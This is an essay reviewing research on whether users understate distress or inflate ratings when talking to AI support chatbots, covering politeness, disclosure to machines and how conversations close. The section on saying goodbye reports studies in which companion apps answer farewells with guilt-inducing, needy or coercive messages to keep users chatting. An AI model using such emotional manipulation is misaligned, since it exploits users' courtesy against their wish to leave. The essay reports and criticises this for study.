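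Another difference is that participants rated the machine, whereas users of a support system often rate their own distress. "How anxious are you, from 0 to 10?" can seem to be only about the user, which would give the user little reason to be polite. But when the same question comes before and after a conversation, the second answer is clearly a rating of the conversation, and users may treat it as one.

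A simple, direct test would have people talk to a chatbot based on a language model, then randomly assign half of them to answer questions from the chatbot itself and the rest to answer on an unconnected form. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Existing studies collected ratings without varying who or what asked for them.

The largest study is *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to chat for 10 to 15 minutes with one of six language models. CLUE, an automated interviewer built on a language model, then asked whether the model they had chatted with had understood them and met their needs, and what could be better. It also asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The team kept 1,206 sessions after removing incomplete and careless ones.

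Users' ratings were more favorable than their written answers. The average rating was 4.58 out of 5, but when another language model scored the written answers as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3), users' general impressions averaged only 1.97. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Llama 3.3 had the highest user rating but the second-lowest score for general impressions, while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rating and the second-highest score for impressions.

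The gap between the ratings and the written answers looks like politeness, but the asker effect cannot explain it, because the same interviewer collected both. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to leniency, since people differ in how generously they use rating scales and may not think much about the number they pick. The interviewer also asked what could be improved and followed up on short answers, which would bring out faults that a satisfied user might not otherwise mention. Written answers to the more specific questions were more positive, at 2.60 for understanding and 2.29 for meeting needs, so "mediocre" may partly reflect how the scoring model read vague replies. The participants also had a motive to be kind, because the study admitted only workers whose previous clients had approved 99% of their tasks, and people who depend on approval may be reluctant to give a client's product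 a 2.

The gap runs the opposite way from that hinted at in the therapy research, where clients seemed more likely to pretend in conversation than on a form. The questions probably explain the difference. It is easy to say "better" when a hopeful therapist asks how the week went, whereas CLUE asked people to explain themselves. Free text can be more honest than a number if the question gives people something to say other than yes, but it isn't more honest in general.

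Ratings depend partly on the personality of the person giving them. Papangelis and colleagues, whose chatbot asked users to rate it, measured agreeableness by having the chatbot tell a story about a party and ask, for example, whether the user would have checked on a guest who looked sad. In their model, based on the 195 users they could analyse, the most agreeable users gave ratings about 0.6 points higher out of 5 than the least agreeable. They thought agreeable users were more likely to be rating generously than having better conversations. Two questions are a crude test of personality, and users who say they would help a sad guest may also be inclined to give the chatbot a favourable rating when it asks for one.

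This can mislead a company that compares two versions of a chatbot if one version attracts or keeps more agreeable users. In the same study, people who accepted the offer of a story rated the chatbot 3.63 on average, and those who declined rated it 3.0. The difference may only mean that agreeable users were more likely to accept, so a developer could be wrong to conclude that stories improve conversations.

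### Saying "please" is not a rating

Journalists often cite surveys of people's manners toward chatbots as evidence that users treat chatbots as people. EnterpriseAM describes a December 2024 survey by the publisher Future in which most people said they were polite to AI. Asked why, 82% said it felt like the polite thing to do, and 18% were afraid that AI might one day hold their manners against them. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* cites a survey by Tidio, a seller of customer-service chatbots, that found most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once but still thanked it.

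People are less polite to AI in practice than they say they are in surveys. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations and found 81.5% blunt, meaning terse requests with no softening and no acknowledgment of the replies. Only 5.6% were polite and 0.4% deferential. Many of these conversations were presumably about ordinary work, and people probably write differently about a bereavement than about a spreadsheet. Still, the finding fits poorly with the idea that users can't help treating a machine as a person. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites earlier research in which people softened their words for human partners and were more direct with AI.

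Users also become less polite as they continue talking to an AI. In the largest experiment on the subject, *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete a series of text-based tasks with a conversational AI and counted markers of politeness in what they wrote. Depending on the group, the AI had a robot icon, a human face icon or no icon. Politeness fell over time, recovered briefly at the start of a second task and then fell again. It fell faster than in a comparison set of conversations between humans. A human face slowed the decline. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, note that the experiment ran from May to July 2024 with a single unnamed model, so people may behave differently with current systems.

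Thanks follow a different pattern from politeness in general. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users seldom said thank you at the start of a conversation, became more likely to as it went on, and typically did so in their last message. Both patterns could hold if people stop saying "please" and "could you" as they settle into a task, then say thank you when they leave.

We can't infer from users' politeness whether they inflate their ratings. A user can thank a chatbot and then give a rating of 3 out of 10. Typing "please" takes a moment, is often a habit, and doesn't require the user to claim anything or hold any belief about the machine. Some people may also say it because they expect better answers. Mehta and colleagues found that polite prompts improved the quality of replies by up to 11%, though not in every language or with every model. To inflate a rating, a person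 has to have an opinion and then report a more favorable one.

The distinction no longer holds when the courtesy is itself a report, as in "thanks, I feel better now". Software that judges mood from the wording of a chat can also make the opposite error and mistake the gradual loss of politeness before the closing thank-you for a worsening mood. Politeness can also produce differential masking. Lazebnik and colleagues' result suggests that if a company gives one version of its chatbot a human face and compares users' wording across versions, the version with the face will appear to leave people happier, even if it helps them no more than the other.

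## When people tell a machine more than a person

Shame and embarrassment keep many therapy clients quiet, and people have less reason to feel either in front of a machine. AI support systems might therefore get franker answers than therapists do, and masking might be a smaller problem than the clinical evidence suggests. Researchers have tested this idea since the late 1960s, and it has mostly held up for questions about embarrassing facts. But a user who says "I feel better now" is only partly answering that kind of question.

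### Computer forms

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. Each compared what people disclosed on a computer with what they disclosed to an interviewer or on paper. Many questions were about subjects such as mental health, drug use and criminal records. On average, people disclosed 0.33 standard deviations more on the computer, or 0.21 more without six outlying experiments.

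The size of the effect depended heavily on what the computer was compared with. People disclosed 0.62 standard deviations more on a computer than in a face-to-face interview, but only 0.20 more than on paper. If distress ratings from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points, those differences are about 1.2 and 0.4 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the interviewer, which paper forms also do.

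The effect was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), and larger among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler had expected a larger effect among patients, because other people make decisions about patients' lives and patients have more to fear from disclosure. They also point out that patients may simply have known less about computers.

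The advantage shrank over the years. It averaged 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 and 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and was significantly lower again from 1992 to 1994. The decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients. People may have learned that a computer keeps what they type, but then the effect should have been smaller among students, who presumably knew computers best, and the data did not show that. Another possibility is that early programs often didn't let people go back and change an answer, so some of the apparent honesty of the 1970s may have been admissions that people would have deleted if they could.

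Later meta-analyses disagree about whether computers have any advantage over paper. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* combined 460 results from 125,672 people and found that they reported more undesirable behaviour on a computer, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* examined scales for social desirability, personality and psychopathology, and found practically no difference (0.01). People seem to disclose more particular facts, such as drug use, on a computer, but describe themselves in general the same way. Most of the PHQ-9 is closer to general self-description, so moving it from paper to a screen probably changes the total very little, though the item about self-harm may be an exception.

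### An interviewer with and without an audience

Unlike a form, an AI support system responds to users and often expresses sympathy. The best-known experiment on a sympathetic machine used a virtual interviewer, an animated figure on a screen that held a spoken conversation. For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health-screening interview. The figure opened with small talk, went on to symptoms ("How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?") and finished with questions to lift the mood. It nodded, asked people to say more, and told them it was sorry to hear about their troubles.

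The team told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. It told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing the interviewer's replies. Regardless of what participants were told, a person ran some of the interviews and a program ran the rest, so the design separated the effect of believing a person was in control from the effect of a person actually being in control.

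Only people's belief about whether they were talking to a program affected how inhibited they felt. Those who thought they were talking to a program later reported less fear that the interviewer had judged them, with an average score of 16.5 against 18.6. The team reports an effect of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The same group also scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on impression management, a result of borderline statistical significance. Self-deception did not differ significantly, as Paulhus's distinction would predict.

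These measures show how people felt and how favourably they described themselves on a form, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of disclosure. A journal article on the experiment, led by Gale Lucas, came closer to one. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that an outside observer rated participants' willingness to disclose when answering questions such as "How close are you to your family?", and that those who believed they were talking to a program were more open. They also showed more intense sadness on their faces. That may be the most relevant result for masking, because people probably plan their expressions less carefully than their words.

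The experiment has two weaknesses. The team excluded more than a third of the participants, including everyone who didn't believe what they were told about the interviewer, so the groups it compared were no longer strictly random. And the people in the "human" condition thought a stranger was watching them through a screen, which is more like surveillance than therapy. One complained about the people listening in: "I don't even know these people." The result is good evidence that an unseen audience inhibits people, but weaker evidence about the effect of a therapist whom a client knows and trusts. It also suggests that chatbot users who picture company staff reading their conversations will lose some of the benefit.

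*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by members of the same group, compared a virtual interviewer with written forms. Its first study analysed the answers of 24 National Guard members, just back from a year in Afghanistan, to three questions about post-traumatic stress. They reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, which goes into their military records, 0.33 on an anonymous version, and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. In a second study, 126 soldiers and veterans reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on an anonymous form, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was clear among people with milder symptoms (0.53 against 0.17) and absent among the rest.

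Lucas and colleagues think the interviewer's apparent warmth drew out symptoms that anonymity alone did not. But everyone filled in the anonymous form first, so they had already been thinking about their symptoms when the interviewer asked. The interviewer also invited them to talk, and coders then scored the replies as yes or no. Someone who would tick "no" for nightmares might well describe one bad night if asked to tell a story. The contrast between milder and more severe cases could partly be regression to the mean, since the team chose the milder group by its low scores on another written questionnaire.

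People also make less social effort for a machine. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, put 40 students through a mock job interview in which a recorded, slightly distorted voice asked ten questions. They told half the students that the voice belonged to a person and half that it came from a computer. A hidden camera showed that students smiled on 13% of questions for the "person" and 8% for the "computer". Students also kept talking to fill a silence on 47% of questions for the person and 28% for the computer. These differences appeared even though many students doubted that the person was real.

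The smiles apparently had little to do with enjoyment, because students in the two groups reported similar moods and gave the interviewer similar ratings, although the experiment had too few students to rule out a moderate difference in ratings. Students clearly found the interviewer more likeable if it had given them the job, whether they thought it was a person or a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund read the smiles as attempts to engage or appease someone whose opinion mattered. If users feel less need to appease a chatbot than a person, they should also feel less need to tell it that it has helped.

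### Machines that seem like somebody

If people tell machines more because nobody is there, they should tell them less when the machines seem more like people. Tourangeau and colleagues tested this in a web survey with 3,047 respondents. Some saw a photograph of a male or female researcher with a personal introduction, and others saw only a logo. Some versions of the survey also addressed people by name and repeated their earlier answers to them, while others used impersonal language.

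None of this made people more guarded. Of seven possible embarrassing admissions, such as having used cocaine or not having voted, they made an average of 3.30 in the chatty version and 3.27 in the impersonal one. Their scores on two scales of socially desirable responding did not differ either. The samples were large enough that even a small effect should have been visible. Attitudes to the roles of men and women did differ slightly. On a scale from 8 to 24, respondents who saw the female researcher gave more feminist answers (18.19) than those who saw the male researcher (17.77). They may have been tactful toward the woman in the picture, though Tourangeau and colleagues think the picture may simply have brought women to mind.

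A photograph in a survey is a weak imitation of a person, and experiments with chatbots have been less reassuring. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) had 178 people answer questions from a chatbot with a picture of a woman, a picture of a robot, or no picture. People wrote longer and more revealing answers about their greatest fear when the chatbot had the woman's face. They also claimed to have given up their seats to strangers more often than people who saw no picture. This difference is unlikely to reflect how the groups really behaved, so some people probably exaggerated. However, the team made many comparisons and found few differences, and nobody could check whether people had really given up their seats.

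Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a similar result in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, their review of research on AI interviewers. In a 2022 experiment by Rhim and colleagues, survey respondents disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot, but also showed slightly more social desirability bias. Both effects could occur together if people are more willing to confide in a humanlike interviewer and also more eager to impress it. If so, making a chatbot warmer could lead people to have longer, more personal conversations with it while also overstating how well they are coping.

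Long use may strengthen this effect. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients' social desirability bias increased over time with a virtual human but decreased with a text-based system. Most disclosure experiments lasted a single session, so they would have missed such a change.

Some people are more forthcoming when they think the listener is human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, even though most suspected that both were chatbots. However, their answers to D12 were more emotional, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. The questions covered fairly neutral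 subjects such as work and personal goals. People may write more to a human out of courtesy, and long answers are not necessarily honest.

In *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018) had 55 Japanese students complete two mental health interviews in random order, one with a virtual agent and one with an experienced psychologist. The students felt much more rapport with the psychologist and told him about past depression and current anxiety more often and in more detail. However, they disclosed eating disorders more often and in more detail to the agent. One student told the agent that she binged more than twice a week but told the psychologist that she did so once in six months. Another reported a lower weight to the agent than to the psychologist.

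The two interviews followed different scripts, and the psychologist may have found more depression because he asked more questions over a longer time. The eating disorder results come from only four students, who may have been responding to the interviewer's gender, since the agent was female and the psychologist male. Still, most users come to an AI support system with low mood and anxiety, and this experiment doesn't support the idea that people admit these more readily to a machine.

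### Comfort and honesty

Hardly any of this research checked whether people's answers were true. Researchers usually treat more admissions as a sign of more honesty. That is reasonable for cocaine use, since few people would falsely claim it, but less safe for distress, which people can overstate as well as understate. A higher distress score on a machine may be more accurate, or people may find it easier to complain to a machine.

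People's reports of their own comfort are even weaker evidence. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI interviewer, based on a language model, that called members of an American survey panel and asked them up to 123 questions, including some about money, crime and violence. VKL Research, where three of the authors work, built the interviewer. A human interviewer later called people back, and most of those who answered said they had been at least as comfortable discussing these sensitive topics with the AI as they would have been with a person. In the second round, six said they had been more comfortable.

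Only 24 people took part in that follow-up. Of the 70 who had answered the phone, 29 hung up during the introduction, when the AI identified itself, and the follow-up left them out. A few respondents gave the same answer to a whole series of questions without listening to them, and the team suspects that people feel freer to do this when no human is on the line. The survey did not compare answers to the sensitive questions with answers that similar people gave to a human interviewer, so it cannot show whether anyone was more honest with the AI.

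In the same survey, respondents who sat through the long version of the AI's call rated their experience at the end about the same as those who got a short version with 46 questions. When the human called days later, the long version was much less popular. People may have been too polite to tell the AI that its call was too long, but a simpler explanation is that many who got fed up had quit before the rating question, whereas the human also called people who had stopped partway.

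### Facts about oneself and verdicts on the helper

Research on disclosure and research on politeness can both be right because they asked people different kinds of questions. Weisband and Kiesler's studies mostly asked for facts about the person answering, such as symptoms or drug use. In the same-computer experiment, people evaluated the computer that had taught them. People have a reason to hide shameful facts from someone who might judge them. That reason disappears when there is no judge, but people may still want to be kind when asked how well a helper did.

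Tourangeau and colleagues' results fit this distinction fairly well, since admissions about drugs and drinking stayed the same while opinions that might please or offend the researcher in the picture shifted a little. The virtual interviewer experiment fits less well, because participants rated the system's usability slightly higher when they thought it was automatic. Kindness toward the hidden operator should have raised ratings among those who thought a person was controlling it. The difference was not quite significant, and people may have been more impressed by an automatic system than by one controlled by a person.

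The table sets out the direction of bias that these motives predict, with the state of the evidence in brackets.

| Question about | Example | Asked by a person | Asked by a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shameful fact | "How often do you binge?" | Problem understated (good evidence) | Understated less (good evidence for computer forms, little for chatbots) |
| General distress | "How low have you felt this week?" | Distress understated (surveys of therapy clients) | Understated slightly less (mixed evidence) |
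| The helper | "Was I helpful?" | Help overstated (surveys of clients, but no effect in an experiment with forms) | Overstated slightly, if at all (experiments with older machines) |
| Both at once | "Do you feel better after talking to me?" | Improvement overstated (no direct test) | Improvement overstated, probably by less (no direct test) |

"Do you feel better after talking to me?" belongs in the last row because a user who honestly answers "no" is both admitting that they are still struggling and telling the helper that it failed. Shame and kindness both make a client more likely to say "yes" to a therapist. Shame should have less effect when a chatbot asks, and the experiments on older machines suggest that the effect of kindness is weak too. This gives good reason to expect less masking toward chatbots than toward therapists on this question.

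If people are more candid with a machine, that is a stronger reason to trust their individual ratings than to trust the improvement a company calculates from ratings before and after a conversation. Suppose a user's distress falls from 8 to 7. With a therapist, she lowers both ratings by 2 points out of shame and the second by another point out of kindness, so she reports 6 and then 4. With a chatbot, she feels no shame but is equally kind, so she reports 8 and then 6. The ratings she gives the chatbot are much closer to the truth, but in both cases she appears to have improved by 2 points instead of 1. This is because kindness lowers only the second rating, while shame lowers both equally and so doesn't affect the difference.

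If a user becomes franker during the conversation, the app can make the opposite error and record improvement as decline. A user whose distress is 8 may report only 5 at the start, then come to trust the system and accurately report 7 at the end. Her distress has fallen by 1 point, but the app records that the conversation made her 2 points worse.

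## Playing down distress to leave, to spare the companion or to avoid a crisis response

Users may also say "I feel better now" to end a chat that has gone on too long, to comfort a companion that seems hurt, or to stop a system from reacting to a sign of danger. The evidence for these motives is uneven. Researchers have recorded people using hopeful remarks to get off the phone, and have seen participants reassure a chatbot while trying to leave it. The idea that users hide signs of danger from chatbots to avoid a response rests mainly on how people behave with human therapists.

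### Leaving

People rarely end a conversation by just falling silent. Schegloff and Sacks explain why in *Opening up Closings*, using recordings of natural conversations. Whenever a speaker could be finished, someone else may start, so turn-taking alone never ends a conversation. If one person falls silent, the other attributes the silence to them and looks for a reason, such as anger or pique. The two therefore must reach a point together where neither expects the other to speak.

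People end a conversation by exchanging goodbyes, but a speaker can't say goodbye at just any point, because the other person may still have something to bring up. So one of them first says "well" or "okay" and adds nothing, which gives the other a chance to raise a new subject. If the other person passes too, they can say goodbye.

These small words lead up to a goodbye only when the current topic is already over. One way to end a topic is to offer conventional wisdom that nobody would dispute. In one of the calls, Theresa remarks that things always work out for the best. Her friend says "Oh certainly", and they say goodbye a few words later. The remark works because it is easy to agree with and because disagreeing would reopen the topic.

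The literal meaning of such a remark hardly matters. In another call, a man who has learned that his friend is going out to dinner tells her to get dressed and collect her free food. She says "Okay then", and they hang up. She has agreed to end the call but hasn't promised to get dressed. Schegloff and Sacks argue that nobody can work out what these remarks do by analysing them out of sequence. Software makes this mistake when it scores "I'll be fine" as a statement about mood without looking at the goodbye that follows.

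Jefferson (1988), in *On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation*, found that when people tell their troubles, certain elements recur in certain positions, although the pattern was complete in some conversations and distorted in others. Speakers often turn to something positive near the end. Beach, in *Managing Optimism*, cites Elizabeth Holt's study of ten conversations in which someone reported a death. In all ten, the speakers moved on to something positive, for example that the person had died peacefully. Holt saw a strong link between these moves and the end of the topic, which was often also the end of the call.

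Beach studied phone calls within one family during the 13 months between a mother's cancer diagnosis and her death. In the first call, the father tells his son that painkillers are hardly helping her. The son says only a quiet "wow," and the father then mentions two nice things that happened to her that day. The call continued for more than 15 minutes after this, so people can use a hopeful remark to leave a painful subject and keep talking. The father had just described her pain in detail, and the nice things had really happened, so he wasn't masking anything. The recordings show that hopeful remarks help people move on, but they don't show how often people make them insincerely.

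Users of an AI support chat have a reason to end on a hopeful note. Schegloff and Sacks describe conversations that people expect from the start to be about one topic, and that naturally end when the topic does. If a woman opens a chat because she is afraid of a hospital appointment, her fear is the topic, and she can close it neatly by saying the fear has eased. She could also say "I have to go", which makes no claim about her feelings. But that leaves her problem unsolved, which some users may find awkward after several paragraphs of advice.

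Counsellors sometimes ask people what they gained from a conversation. Thell and Perakyla (2018) analysed a radio programme on which a psychologist talked to callers about their problems. At the end of a call, the psychologist invited the caller to say what they might have gained. This let callers judge the conversation for themselves and let the psychologist check how they now understood their problem. The psychologist also used the question to bring the call to a close, which would have been harder if the caller had replied "nothing".

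Jager and Stommel's *The risk of metacommunication to manage interactional trouble in online chat counseling* describes a comparison of phone and chat sessions at a Dutch information service for alcohol and drugs, which found that chat sessions were harder to close. The client starts the conversation, and only the client can say whether the help was enough, so the client is expected to end it. In chat, clients often don't say that it was enough, and counsellors try to get them to. A counsellor who asks "does that help?" to wrap up will tend to hear that it does. On the other hand, if clients often leave without saying they were helped, they can't feel much obligation to report improvement.

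A human listener can also keep the conversation open when someone plays down their distress. *Transformative practice and its interactional challenges in COVID-19 telephone contact tracing* reproduces a call in which a woman in Flanders tells a contact tracer about trouble with a neighbour. Her voice cracks as she says that it's not the end of the world. The tracer agrees, but adds that it isn't pleasant either. The woman keeps talking, and a little later remarks on how much a person can suffer. A text chatbot would have received her words without the crack in her voice, and could easily have taken them as good news.

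### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Most people leave chatbots without saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye, including abbreviations such as "gtg". They found goodbyes in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Users who had sent more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and more than half did in very long conversations.

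The list of goodbyes probably missed remarks like "thanks, I feel better now", so these percentages don't show how often users report improvement in order to leave. They do suggest that most users feel free to close the app in the middle of an exchange, which few people would do on the phone. Exit remarks are therefore likely to matter most in long conversations. The chatbot's style could matter too, because a person with nothing to add says "okay" and waits, while a chatbot usually writes another full reply, so a user may wait a long time for it to pass up a turn. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* found that language models imitating spoken conversations generally took much longer turns than human speakers.

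Some companion apps discourage people from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each of six popular apps, and examined the replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In these replies, the apps told the user it was too early to go, hinted at something still to come, or described holding the user back by force. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for mental health and wellness, gave no manipulative replies.

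The team then tested such replies in an experiment with 1,161 adults, who talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then chose one of three farewells to send it. Jessie answered one group with a plain goodbye and each of the other groups with one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each manipulative reply, and noted whether people responded politely or negatively.

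| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average number of further messages | Polite, among those who kept writing | Negative, among those who kept writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | Not coded | Not coded |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 55.3% | 6.4% |
| Jessie exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Jessie demands an answer | 1.46 | 39.1% | 10.9% |
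| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 43.5% | 32.6% |
| Jessie has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 22.4% | 4.1% |

Across the 250 conversations, 42.8% of people responded politely and 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, with many doing both. When Jessie asked one participant whether it mattered to them at all, they replied, "You have been more than enough." People comforted the chatbot even after making clear that they were leaving. One person offered to talk again after eight that evening, just after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm.

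The experiment measured politeness and did not require anyone to mask distress. The participants were paid volunteers who had not come for help, and the researchers did not ask how they felt about their own lives. The person who told Jessie that it had been more than enough was describing Jessie rather than their own feelings. The study can't show whether people would also reassure it by saying "I'm fine now, honestly" while still distressed.

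The 42.8% also overstates how common politeness was, because the team coded only people who wrote at least one more message. The plea that Jessie needed the user drew less than one further message per person on average, and many people presumably ignored it. Still, these participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and it was behaving badly. If a fair number of them were still polite about leaving, some users of a kind and helpful system probably soften their goodbyes by saying it has helped.

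Polite endings can distort any measure based on the wording of chats. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* tracked help-seekers' language in text chats with human counsellors at a crisis helpline. Words for negative emotion, suffering, distress and suicidality became less common from the beginning of the chats to the middle, and again from the middle to the end. When the researchers divided the chats into nine overlapping stretches, negative language rose slightly from the first to the second and then declined.

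Politeness probably explains some of the decline in negative language at the very end, but it can't easily explain why that language was already falling well before then. People might have felt relieved by that point, or they may have finished describing their troubles and begun to discuss what to do about them.

The risk is greater when a company compares two versions of a chatbot. Suppose it tries each version in 1,000 conversations, and in both cases 200 users really feel better and say so. The first version lets users leave when they seem to be done. The second always asks another question, and 50 more users falsely say they feel better so they can leave. The company counts 250 reports of improvement against 200, so the second version appears to help 25% more people. This is differential masking, even though the users' false reports don't come from embarrassment or affection. It could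 do further damage if the company also uses closing messages as a reward signal in training.

### Sparing the companion

In Beach's recordings, the mother says that the news is very bad and then tells her son that she has to find a reason to keep fighting and stay hopeful. Beach thinks she chose her words partly to protect him from having to face a hopeless illness. Seriously ill people often hide their distress so that their families won't worry. They have a good reason, since their families would suffer. A user would have a similar reason to hide her distress from a companion if she felt it could suffer too.

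In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health, dated 2017 to 2021, from a Reddit community for users of Replika, a companion app. Some users had become emotionally dependent on Replika in ways that resembled dependence on another person. They also felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. This differs from an ordinary attachment to a phone or a game, where users don't feel they have to care for the object's feelings.

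This is the clearest evidence that a user could want to spare a chatbot, but it doesn't show that users hide distress for that reason. A user who thinks that Replika gets lonely might visit it more often, apologise for being away, or hide a bad week from it, and only the last is masking. The posts also can't show how common this feeling of responsibility is. Laestadius and colleagues selected posts relevant to mental health from a forum that presumably attracts the most committed users, which makes sense in a study of possible harms but would inflate any estimate of how common the feeling is.

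Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users and concluded that people who are distressed and short of human company can become attached to a chatbot if they find its replies emotionally supportive. If attachment leads users to mask their distress, those who mask most would include many of the most distressed. The average effect could then be small even if there are large errors in the reports that matter most. Fourteen interviews are enough to suggest how such an attachment forms, but far too few to test whether the most distressed users mask more.

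Users can want to spare a chatbot without believing that it is a person. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who use Replika and ChatGPT, found that participants formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. It also found that some people confided in ChatGPT about their feelings and some used Replika as a writing assistant, so the motive to spare a chatbot may not be confined to products sold as companions. A survey that asked users whether chatbots have feelings would be a poor way to find those who might spare one, because a user could sincerely answer no and still feel bad about disappointing it.

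Companion apps themselves create some of the user's worry about hurting the companion. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, new users said goodbye after four exchanges, and about 8% of the replies from the five manipulative apps implied that leaving hurt the chatbot. Someone who uses such an app every evening could get this message repeatedly. By contrast, the chatbots and computers in most experiments on politeness never claimed that they would suffer.

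The best experimental evidence, however, counts against guilt as the reason people keep talking after they try to leave. After the conversation with Jessie, participants rated their remorse, their guilt about trying to leave and their wish to apologise. De Freitas and colleagues then tested which emotions statistically accounted for the extra time and messages. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear one more thing, and anger explained why they sent more messages and words after the manipulative replies, but guilt explained none of the increase. Jessie's plea that it existed only for the user seems to have put people off. One participant's Reddit post about the study started a discussion in which people called the chatbot clingy, whiny and possessive.

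In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and imagined that they were using the app. Their inclination to stop using it was 70 out of 100 among those who read a needy reply and 46 among those who read a neutral one. Neediness therefore seems a bad way for a chatbot to win sympathy from new users.

The finding about guilt is limited because the researchers asked whether guilt made people stay. Someone who felt guilty could say something comforting and leave immediately, and this analysis would not distinguish her from someone who felt no guilt. Participants also rated their emotions only after any further conversation had ended, when they may have felt sillier about apologising to a program. De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt, because guilt usually arises between people who are already close.

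The researchers tested whether longer acquaintance mattered, but only by comparing 5 minutes of conversation with 15. Among the 1,160 participants, the length made no difference to how long they stayed or how much they wrote. The manipulative reply was always a promise of one more thing to say, which works through curiosity, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about guilt, and even less about a companion that someone has talked to for a year. The researchers think that much longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen appeals to guilt.

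Users in long relationships with a companion may be either more or less likely to spare it. People who find a needy companion unpleasant will probably delete it, so those who remain after a year are either unbothered by its pleas or moved by them. An experiment with newly recruited adults would then understate how guilty long-term users feel. But familiarity may make people blunter, as some experiments on politeness suggest. A user may feel able to tell an old companion, as she would an old friend, that she feels terrible and that its advice was useless.

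On this evidence, playing down distress to spare the AI is probably rare among occasional users of general chatbots, but plausible among a minority of devoted companion users. It is unclear how large that minority is or how much its members understate their distress. Researchers could find out by asking long-term users to keep a private mood diary and comparing it with what they tell the companion on the same days. If users are sparing the companion, the diary should show more distress than the chat, especially on days when the companion has said it worries about them.

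### Avoiding what the system does

A user who mentions suicide may trigger a response she doesn't want. The mildest is a message about where to get help. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it trained ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. In December 2025, Anthropic described a small classifier model that scans conversations with Claude for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. When it detects them, the user sees a banner with ways to reach a helpline.

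In September 2025, OpenAI announced it would start sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company said these models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

Other responses involve people. The parental controls OpenAI introduced the same month let parents link their account to a teenager's. If the system detects possible signs of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI had said in August that it was not referring users' self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

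These are the companies' own descriptions of what they do. The idea that users say less as a result is an inference, drawn mainly from therapy, where many clients hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being sent to hospital. The small study of National Guard members adds little support, because members reported only slightly fewer symptoms on the form for their military records than on the anonymous one.

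The inference is stronger for some responses than for others, because users can avoid only what they expect. Parental alerts are the most likely to make people hold back. A teenager with a linked account knows in advance that her parents might hear about what she writes, and the consequence for her could be as serious as anything a therapist might do. A helpline message has much less serious consequences, but it appears in the conversation itself, so a user can learn from a single experience which kind of remark triggers it. If she wanted to be listened to and received a phone number, she may use milder words next time.

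A change of model is harder to anticipate. A user may notice only that the replies have become more careful or less warm, and may not connect this with what she said. If she does, she might play down her distress to avoid the change, or she might be more open because she finds the more careful replies better.

Some users will also be more open because of these measures. A person who isn't sure whether to mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may be relieved when it takes them seriously, and a teenager may want her parents to know but be unable to tell them. The therapy figures can't show whether more users would hide their distress from a machine or be more open about it.

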